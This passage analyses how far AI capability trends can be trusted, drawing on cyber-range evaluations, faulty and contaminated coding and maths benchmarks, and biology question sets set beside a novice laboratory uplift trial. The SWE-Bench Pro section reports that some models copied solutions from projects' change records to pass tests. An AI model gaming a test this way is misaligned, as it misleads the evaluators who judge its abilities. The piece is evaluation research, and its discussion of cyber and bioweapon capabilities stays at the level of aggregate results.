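Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a difference of three or more completions would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. If the improvement is real, the model's date on a trend chart is ambiguous, because one name covers two levels of ability.

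The first completion of a range also looks more sudden than the progress that led to it. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and a single failure ended the attempt, a model with a 95% chance of success at each step would complete the range 19% of the time, and one with a 98% chance would complete it 52% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the average number of steps completed is still a better measure of gradual change than whether a model finishes the range. pointestimate notes that Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt.

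Even the average does not yet provide a long trend. According to AISI, the newest models in its April chart had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Some earlier models had 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens and five beyond that, while the oldest stopped at 10 million. pointestimate declined to fit a trend line because most of the older results were not comparable. AISI has only two ranges, so it doesn't calculate horizons from them either.

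A model can also rank differently on ranges than on narrow tasks. In July, AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download. It matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, which put it four months behind the leading models, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, nearly seven months behind. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular security skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Still, estimates based on the narrow tasks of when freely available models will be able to carry out whole attacks might be too early.

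### What changes when someone defends the network

AISI's ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an intruder that stays hidden gets the same score as one that any security team would notice. In Messick's terms, the test leaves out part of its construct. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered, and says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended ones.

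Active defence can greatly reduce AI attackers' success. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that attackers' success rates across several simulated networks ranged from 41 to 100% without active defence, and from 0 to 55% when AI agents defended the networks.

Testing without defenders could distort a trend as well as a single score. If companies defend themselves with better AI each year, attackers' scores on an undefended range could keep rising while their chances of breaching those companies stay the same. The risk to a business that never updates its software would rise with the score. Scores on an undefended range are therefore a better guide to the risk facing the weakest targets than to the risk facing the average one.

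RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests, and AISI plans to do so. This will make the tests more realistic but also lower the scores. To continue its trend, AISI would need a bridge study that runs the same models on both versions with the same budget.

### Replacing tests as they saturate

Companies replace cyber tests quickly. In April, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview listed results on Cybench (40 capture-the-flag tasks), CyberGym (1,507 past software flaws) and a test on the Firefox 147 web browser. Seven weeks later, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 no longer listed Cybench. It kept CyberGym and a Firefox test, and added ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz.

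Dropping a saturated test makes sense for judging a new model, and Epoch AI says Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench. But continuing a trend on new tests requires a link to the old ones. CyberGym could provide that link only while it still distinguishes between the best models.

Analysts disagree about whether CyberGym is saturated. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. pointestimate considers CyberGym unsaturated and treats Mythos Preview's on-trend score as the best evidence against a large jump in cyber ability. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated. It found that about 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague to identify them. The instructions also don't make clear enough that a model must use the flaw it was given, so a model can crash the program in another way and get no credit.

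The disagreement matters because the best achievable score determines how large a difference in capability a small gap in scores implies. With a slope of 1, the IRT formula puts the two models 0.09 units apart if the maximum is 100% and 0.54 units apart if it is 85%. Epoch AI assumes a maximum of 95%, which gives 0.12, but thinks the real limit may be lower.

Past CyberGym scores have also changed. Epoch AI changed Opus 4.6's score to 74% to match a note in a later Anthropic system card. Revising one model's score changes the apparent gain to the next model, so analysts who copy scores from the original announcements will get a different trend from those who use the corrected ones.

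AISI handles historical comparisons better. When it compares new models with old ones, it uses a fixed set of 70 tasks from its full narrow suite of 96, as NAEP's trend assessment did by keeping its questions constant. Only eight of the 70 tasks are expert-level, so this set too will stop separating the best models, and AISI will need newer tasks to replace it before then.

### Epoch's cyber index

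Epoch AI adapted its general method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The resulting index puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). A month earlier, pointestimate had pooled a smaller set of cyber tests and found Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end of the estimate.

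Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from the results each analyst could include. pointestimate relied on AISI's results for the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which scored close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also had results for the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners, and for newer benchmarks with more room for scores to rise, so its estimate is the better guide to the released model.

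The seven-month lead is still uncertain, partly because the interval is wide. Much of the lead also comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which few models have been tested. Ho and colleagues suspected that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, and if the cyber index shares this fault, it exaggerates the lead. But Epoch AI also lowered the estimate by leaving out Mythos Preview's three completions of Cooling Tower, because AISI had published no average number of steps.

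The component tests also use different scoring rules. Most give the success rate for a single attempt, but one counts a success if any of eight attempts works, and another allows sixteen. This does limited harm if every model on a given test is scored by the same rule, because the fit then treats a test that allows more attempts as an easier one. Changing the rules within a test would do more harm. OpenAI rebuilt its capture-the-flag test between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI keeps the results from the two setups separate.

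The index isn't independent evidence for AISI's trend, because it includes AISI's narrow tasks and The Last Ones. It also doesn't cover every part of an attack. Its tests mostly measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Finding flaws in source code is a separate skill, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for it.

Epoch AI also looked outside the tests for evidence of models' ability to find software flaws. Reports of serious flaws in software from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview. This could be real-world evidence of a large jump in ability. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing power. In curl, which had been heavily checked, including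 by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Separating ability from spending would require giving an older model the same budget on the same code.

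## SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath: faulty questions found after the trend was published

The earlier cases raised doubts mainly about budgets, baselines and links between tests. Some of a test's questions can also be faulty, and nobody may notice until models can solve nearly all the rest. This happened with two coding tests that OpenAI used to track its models' progress and with Epoch AI's FrontierMath. People had cited the scores as evidence of progress for months or years before the faults were found.

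### From research benchmark to risk measure

SWE-bench, the software repair test from the first section, appeared in 2023 as a research benchmark. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is not given the tests that its repair has to pass.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to do software engineering unaided was at the time a key component of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, and OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests to track this level. OpenAI worried that the benchmark understated models' abilities, which is the more dangerous error when people take a low score as reassurance.

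One SWE-bench problem asked for a repair to code that ignored a certain setting. The test passed only if the repair also produced a warning with one exact wording, which the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI asked 93 programmers to screen 1,699 problems, three per problem, and discarded any problem in which at least one of the three saw a serious fault. This removed 68% of the problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of those that remained.

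GPT-4o, with the best harness OpenAI tried, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Part of this increase came from an easier mix of problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if many of the discarded problems were impossible. An analyst who takes early scores from the original set and later ones from Verified will count those 17 points as progress, even though the model was the same. Changing the harness can affect scores even more. GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller subset, SWE-bench Lite, depending on the harness.

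### The audit of February 2026

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The models might have been reaching their limits, or the test might have been running out of solvable questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company investigated by having at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

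Of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems reviewed, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found about 82 faulty, which is 59.4% of the audited problems and 16.4% of the benchmark. It chose those 138 because a strong model kept failing them, and impossible problems are bound to be common among failures, so the 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The Decoder misread the result when it reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

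The real share may be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 problems. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones. Auditors who start from failures won't find tests that are too lenient.

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every problem for up to 15 rounds. For some problems, each model could reproduce the developers' original fix or word-for-word details of the task. In one case, the Gemini model did so when given only the problem's identification number.

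This is convincing evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how much contamination raised the scores. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems were contaminated for each model, and it tested no older models. Contamination would create a false trend only if newer models benefited more than older ones. Older models may have benefited too, since OpenAI warned in 2024 that large models had probably been trained on these problems.

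It can also be hard to tell a leak from expertise. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework being tested. An experienced Django programmer might have remembered it too. Still, such a pass is weak evidence of how the model would handle code it had never seen.

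### How the two faults bend a trend

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, of which 80 are broken, so no model can pass them without having seen the answers. Models A, B, C and D, released a year apart, can solve 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the sound questions. After B is trained, the answers to 100 questions leak, and C and D pass all 100 from memory. Of the leaked questions, 16 are broken, the same proportion as in the whole benchmark.

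| Model | No faults | 80 broken | 100 leaked | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 33.6% | 40% | 33.6% |
| B | 60% | 50.4% | 60% | 50.4% |
| C | 80% | 67.2% | 84% | 73.8% |
| D | 90% | 75.6% | 92% | 80.5% |

Broken questions make late progress look smaller than it is. D fails half as many sound questions as C, but with 80 broken questions the published failure rate falls by only about a quarter, from 32.8% to 24.4%. Even a perfect model would score 84%, so someone who didn't know about the broken questions would see the curve flatten there and might conclude that the models had stopped improving.

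Without faults, the gains from A to B and from B to C would both be 20 points, but leaked questions raise the second to 24. With both faults, the gains are 16.8 and 23.4 points, a slope ratio of 1.4 even though progress did not accelerate. The leak also makes the gain from C to D too small, because C has already passed questions that D would otherwise have been the first to solve. The faults partly cancel in D's score, which looks believable at 80.5%, but they leave a false bend in the trend.

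The real scores on SWE-bench Verified have the same ambiguity. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% means that the number of solved problems went from about 375 to 405. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, failures on the 418 sound ones fell from 43 to 13, which would be rapid progress. But if the later model passed 31 faulty problems from memory, as many as the near-impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved, and the earlier model passed none, the number of sound problems solved went from 375 to 374, which would be no progress. The true amount of progress is probably somewhere in between, since the earlier model is likely to have memorized some answers too.

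Scores kept rising after the audit. Anthropic's June essay, discussed in the first section, describes models as near the maximum on SWE-bench. Any score above about 84% on the Verified set must include some of the 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers judged extremely difficult or impossible. Either the models relied partly on memory, or the reviewers were too pessimistic about some of these problems.

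OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software work, and stopped reporting scores. Its claim about the gains goes further than its evidence, which mainly shows that nobody can interpret the last few points. The Decoder noted a possible strategic motive, since contamination can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. However, OpenAI also found evidence of contamination in its own model, and the case for dropping the benchmark as a measure of the best models doesn't depend on the company's motives.

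### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

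This time OpenAI screened the whole public set with an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the set). Human engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both percentages are shares of the whole set, unlike the 59.4% from February, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

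If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. For 69 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions.

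The models may have guessed what the tests required, or the engineers may have called some tasks broken that were merely awkward. The models may also have cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

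SWE-Bench Pro thus had some faults that lowered scores and others that raised them. Dividing every score by a corrected maximum, as Epoch AI does for some tests in its index, would not correct this trend, and the error would also affect any combined scale that included the trend.

### FrontierMath after its correction

Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath instead of abandoning it. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the share was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes released on 12 June. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in the three main tiers, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4, which contains research-level mathematics. That left 43 problems in Tier 4, two of them public, so scores are normally out of 41.

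The errors had misled Epoch AI's own analysis. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled every available run by every model on the main tiers. The models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch estimated that unlimited further attempts would raise this to at most 70%. Epoch allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which seemed cautious because it had estimated 7% at release. The remaining 20% therefore looked too hard for the models of the time.

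But 43% of those problems turned out to be faulty, so the models of October 2025 may already have solved nearly all of the sound 57% at least once. The solved problems probably don't match the sound ones exactly, because a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty question. Even so, many of the problems that seemed out of reach were faulty. A ceiling near 57% may also explain an apparent slowdown in 2026, when the score on the main tiers rose only from 50.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro to 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

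Tier 4 has changed more dramatically. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. The other scores come from Epoch AI and OpenAI.

| Model | Edition | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | First | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | First | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | First | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | First | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | First | 39.6% |
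| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The score more than doubles from 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro in April to 88% for Claude Fable 5 in June, but the edition also changed between the two. Because 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty, a model that solved only sound problems could score at most about 62% on the first edition. If GPT-5.5 Pro solved only sound problems, its 39.6% would mean it solved about 64% of them. On that rough estimate, half of the apparent jump came from the correction.

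Epoch retested some old models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch's announcement that it had added corrected scores for a selection of notable models. In LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a ranking based largely on Epoch's data, the oldest model with a corrected score is GPT-5 Pro from October 2025, at 19.5%. The ranking therefore has no corrected equivalent of the 5% at launch. It also mixes editions, placing GPT-5.5 Pro eleventh with its old score of 39.6% among models that took the corrected test.

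GPT-5 Pro's results on the two editions are in effect a bridge study with one model, but the comparison is not very clean because the two runs used different setups. The model solved 6 of 48 problems on the first edition and 8 of 41 on the second. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the first run was done by hand in OpenAI's web application, with access to web search. The corrected score comes from Epoch's own harness.

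Testing on the first edition wasn't uniform either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the token budget rose tenfold in November 2025, after models had begun running out of tokens more often. In an earlier trial on the main tiers, the larger budget had raised GPT-5's score from 25% to 29%. In January 2026, Epoch fixed two faulty Tier 4 problems. For one of them, it retested only models that had scored above 10%. This saves money, but it can raise only the scores of models already ahead.

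FrontierMath's private questions allowed a check for leaks that SWE-bench never had. OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see 28 of the first edition's 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it can see, the models should do better on those than on the withheld ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on them, solving 5 of the 28 visible problems and 10 of the 20 withheld ones.

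The withheld problems might be easier, which would hide a leak. Comparing successive models is more informative because the difference in difficulty stays the same. The percentages in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* mean that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 visible and 11 withheld problems. The visible score rose by two problems and the withheld score by one, so there is no sign of a growing leak, although with so few problems only a large one would be noticeable. Epoch did find another kind of shortcut, in which GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem apparently with the help of a 2011 paper that the problem's author hadn't known about.

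### What survives the corrections

The gain on Tier 4 is still large after the corrections. On the corrected edition, GPT-5 Pro solved 8 of 41 problems and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score equivalent to 40, about eleven months later. The gain since launch also remains large under assumptions chosen to minimize it. The best model at launch scored 5%, or about two of 48 problems. If it had deserved credit for all 19 faulty problems as well, it would have had 21, or 44%. If GPT-6 Astra had failed all seven problems that Epoch removed, it would have had 40 of 48, or 83%, which is still 39 points higher.

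No such limit exists for SWE-bench Verified, because nobody has measured how many passes came from memory. But the increase from GPT-4o's 33.2% to 80.9% is about 239 problems, nearly half the benchmark, and memory would have to explain almost all of it for there to have been no real progress. Scores also rose steeply on SWE-Bench Pro, which has different tasks and fewer signs of contamination. So models and their harnesses together almost certainly became much better at repairing code, though it is less certain how much of the gain came from the models alone.

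Broad rankings also remain reliable, at least on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrected edition ranks models similarly but gives them all higher scores. Claims about the pace of progress are much less reliable. The slowdown on SWE-bench Verified in late 2025, the slowdown on FrontierMath's main tiers and the jump on Tier 4 in mid-2026 all appear where a known fault or correction would produce them. Each may still be partly real, but the published scores can't show how much.

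The corrected Tier 4 will not show how fast future models improve either. LLM Reference lists a run from 29 September, less than four months after the correction, in which GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem.

New questions avoid the problem of models having seen the old ones in training, but the results can be hard to compare. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026. The scores fell to 5.5% and 39.0%. GPT-6 Astra's score is 1.3 times its predecessor's on the first version and seven times on the second. The newer flaws may also be harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models had remembered. Later models can train on the newer flaws once they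 and their fixes circulate widely, so a continuing series would need new flaws each time and a way to compare their difficulty.

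## Biology question sets: rising scores compared with laboratory results

Coding benchmarks test models by having them write code, but nobody can safely test biological risk by counting how many people a model helps to make a weapon. Developers have instead relied heavily on written questions about biology and laboratory work. By 2025, the best models answered many of these questions better than experts did. That summer, researchers had novices work in a real laboratory to find out whether models with such high scores would help them.

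### What the question sets ask

WMDP (Nathaniel Li and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology and other fields. The paper also uses them to test unlearning, which means removing such knowledge from a model. LAB-Bench (Jon Laurent and colleagues, 2024) is also multiple-choice, and it compares models with working biologists. It was built to measure how well models handle biology research tasks, so treating its scores as a sign of danger repurposes the benchmark.

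The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to practical work. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed it to test whether someone can work out why an experiment failed and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, it has 322 questions, and about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 still beat 94% of the virologists within their own specialties.

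VCT's format makes its scores harder to interpret than ordinary percentages. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the test-taker must identify all the correct ones. Suppose every question has six statements and a test-taker judges each one independently. If they are right about 78% of the statements, they get 0.78⁶, or 23%, of the questions right. At 85% the score is 38%, and at 92% it is 61%. These equal improvements in judgement add 15 points to the score and then 23, so steady progress looks like acceleration. Similarly, an expert who scores 22% may be right about most individual statements.

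Anthropic published these VCT scores in July 2026:

| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts, average | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% |

The test may have changed since then. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives the full length as 279 questions, 43 fewer than before. It reports results only for the 107 questions that don't require images, on which experts scored 21.1%, close to their overall average. But images may be harder for models than for experts, so a text-only score should not be added to a series of full-test scores. The report also says that VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and does not measure the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

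Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory to identify what newer models can do that older ones could not. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". These gains are better evidence than higher scores on easy recall questions would be, but the link between the difficult tasks and the risk is still a theory, and only results from outside the tests can confirm it.

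### From a score to a safety decision

Developers first used biology question sets to rule out danger, because a model that knew less than experts probably could not replace one. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training make biological weapons. Hindustan Times reports that results such as those on VCT influenced these decisions. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the laboratory trial, concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough because models now beat experts on most of them.

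Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns significant help for people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. Anthropic calls a VCT score notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%. Every Claude model in the table scores at least twice that average, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether a model has crossed the lower threshold, and it applies that threshold's protections as a precaution.

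When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, it combined the question sets with evidence from people. More than a dozen experts tested whether the model could help someone develop a catastrophic weapon and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, meaning its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. If at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given it a 4, Anthropic would have considered that a meaningful sign that the model might have reached the higher threshold.

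Anthropic also gave biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a full protocol for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Participants or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
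| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The apparent decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may come from a change in the trial, because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its work over four days and the later groups had three. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is fairer and shows a sizeable improvement, but even the best protocol had two critical failures and so would not have worked.

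Complete success can lag far behind partial progress, as on AISI's cyber ranges. If all 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, a model averaging 4.3 failures per protocol would have a 0.7% chance of producing a flawless one. Anthropic set its threshold for notable performance at an average below 1.8 failures. At 1.8, the chance would be about 15%.

In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Expert graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and judged the results consistent with those of earlier models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the higher threshold, because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. Question sets test these abilities poorly, so Anthropic relied mainly on the experts and the trials.

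For Opus 5 in July, Anthropic ran only automated tests because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5, although Opus 5 scored slightly higher on VCT. Anthropic's other evidence included a harmless protein-design project, in which Mythos 5 produced all 30 requested designs. One run of an early version of Opus 5 produced 17 after dropping part of the goal, and another produced none. Three runs are very little evidence, but they show how a model can answer more questions correctly and still do worse on a long project.

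Anthropic had also reworded the higher threshold by then. The April version covered models that could significantly help people seeking novel weapons, and Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met a very literal reading of it. The July version required a model to be able to replace the scarce expertise that now limits such work. The new wording is clearer, but the statements that Mythos Preview and Opus 5 were below the threshold don't refer to exactly the same threshold.

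### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether language models help novices in a laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together modelled the steps of producing a virus but used separate, non-hazardous materials.

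An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models. The internet group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The other group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added when they came out in August. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including VCT.

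All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. They then worked alone. For each task, they received a goal but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the difference was not statistically significant.

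Other results favoured the model group, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). That result would normally count as significant, but it is one of several comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group completed the step.

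After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both a slight harm and more than a doubling, but the probability of some benefit was 85.5%.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means a tripling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 17%, but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, which would have raised it to about 12%.

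### Why high scores did not become laboratory success

Four explanations have some support, and each predicts something different about a future trial.

| Explanation | What a new trial should find |
|---|---|
| Novices lack hands-on skill | Newer models add little, and people fail at the bench despite correct advice |
| Novices use models badly | People do better with the same models after more training |
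| The trial was too small | A much larger group shows a modest benefit from the same models |
| The models were outdated | Newer models help similar users, especially with work done on a computer |

Hands-on skill is the most familiar explanation, but it only partly fits the results for individual tasks. Written questions can't test whether someone has a steady hand or can recognize healthy cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people needed to see the work done. However, more than half the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which requires careful manual work, and this was far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. The models also appeared to help most with that task, while they did badly at parts of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer.

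Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined this task more closely. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 succeeded, so manual work looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested several components, only some of them right, and their notebooks showed that they went on to use the wrong ones. The reanalysis classified all 77 people by their last attempt:

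| Result of the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong components | 27 |
| Used the right components but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. The true rate for novices in general may be lower, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, more people failed with a wrong plan than with a workable one. In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

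Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more broadly that lack of laboratory experience is weak protection against misuse. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. The cell-growing results support the estimate for basic techniques. They don't show that novices could carry out a whole project, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into tasks. The article and the reanalysis both come from SecureBio. It also developed VCT, so it has some stake in the view that knowledge matters, but the counts from the notebooks don't depend on that view.

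Poor use of the models also played a part. Benchmark questions are precise and written by experts, whereas a novice may leave out the important detail or fail to notice a wrong answer. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image, although images can help with troubleshooting. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This doesn't rule out poor use, because people who are stuck ask more questions, but it suggests that more use alone would not have been enough.

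Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that people use models poorly, from a trial of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without scientific training answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer coding and planning tasks under one of these two conditions. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. But the models alone often did better than the novices who used them. Novices with models averaged only 28% on VCT, though this was above the expert average.

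Both trials used models from about the same time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so outdated models can't explain why the benefit was 4.16-fold on a computer but about 1.4-fold in the laboratory. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because the ratio can't rise as high when success is already common. In the internet group, 55.3% were able to grow cells, so even perfect success in the other group would have given a ratio of 1.8. The tasks also differed in their relevance to weapons. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter post, argues that all but one of the question sets in Zhang and colleagues' study were too benign to reveal much about weapons risk.

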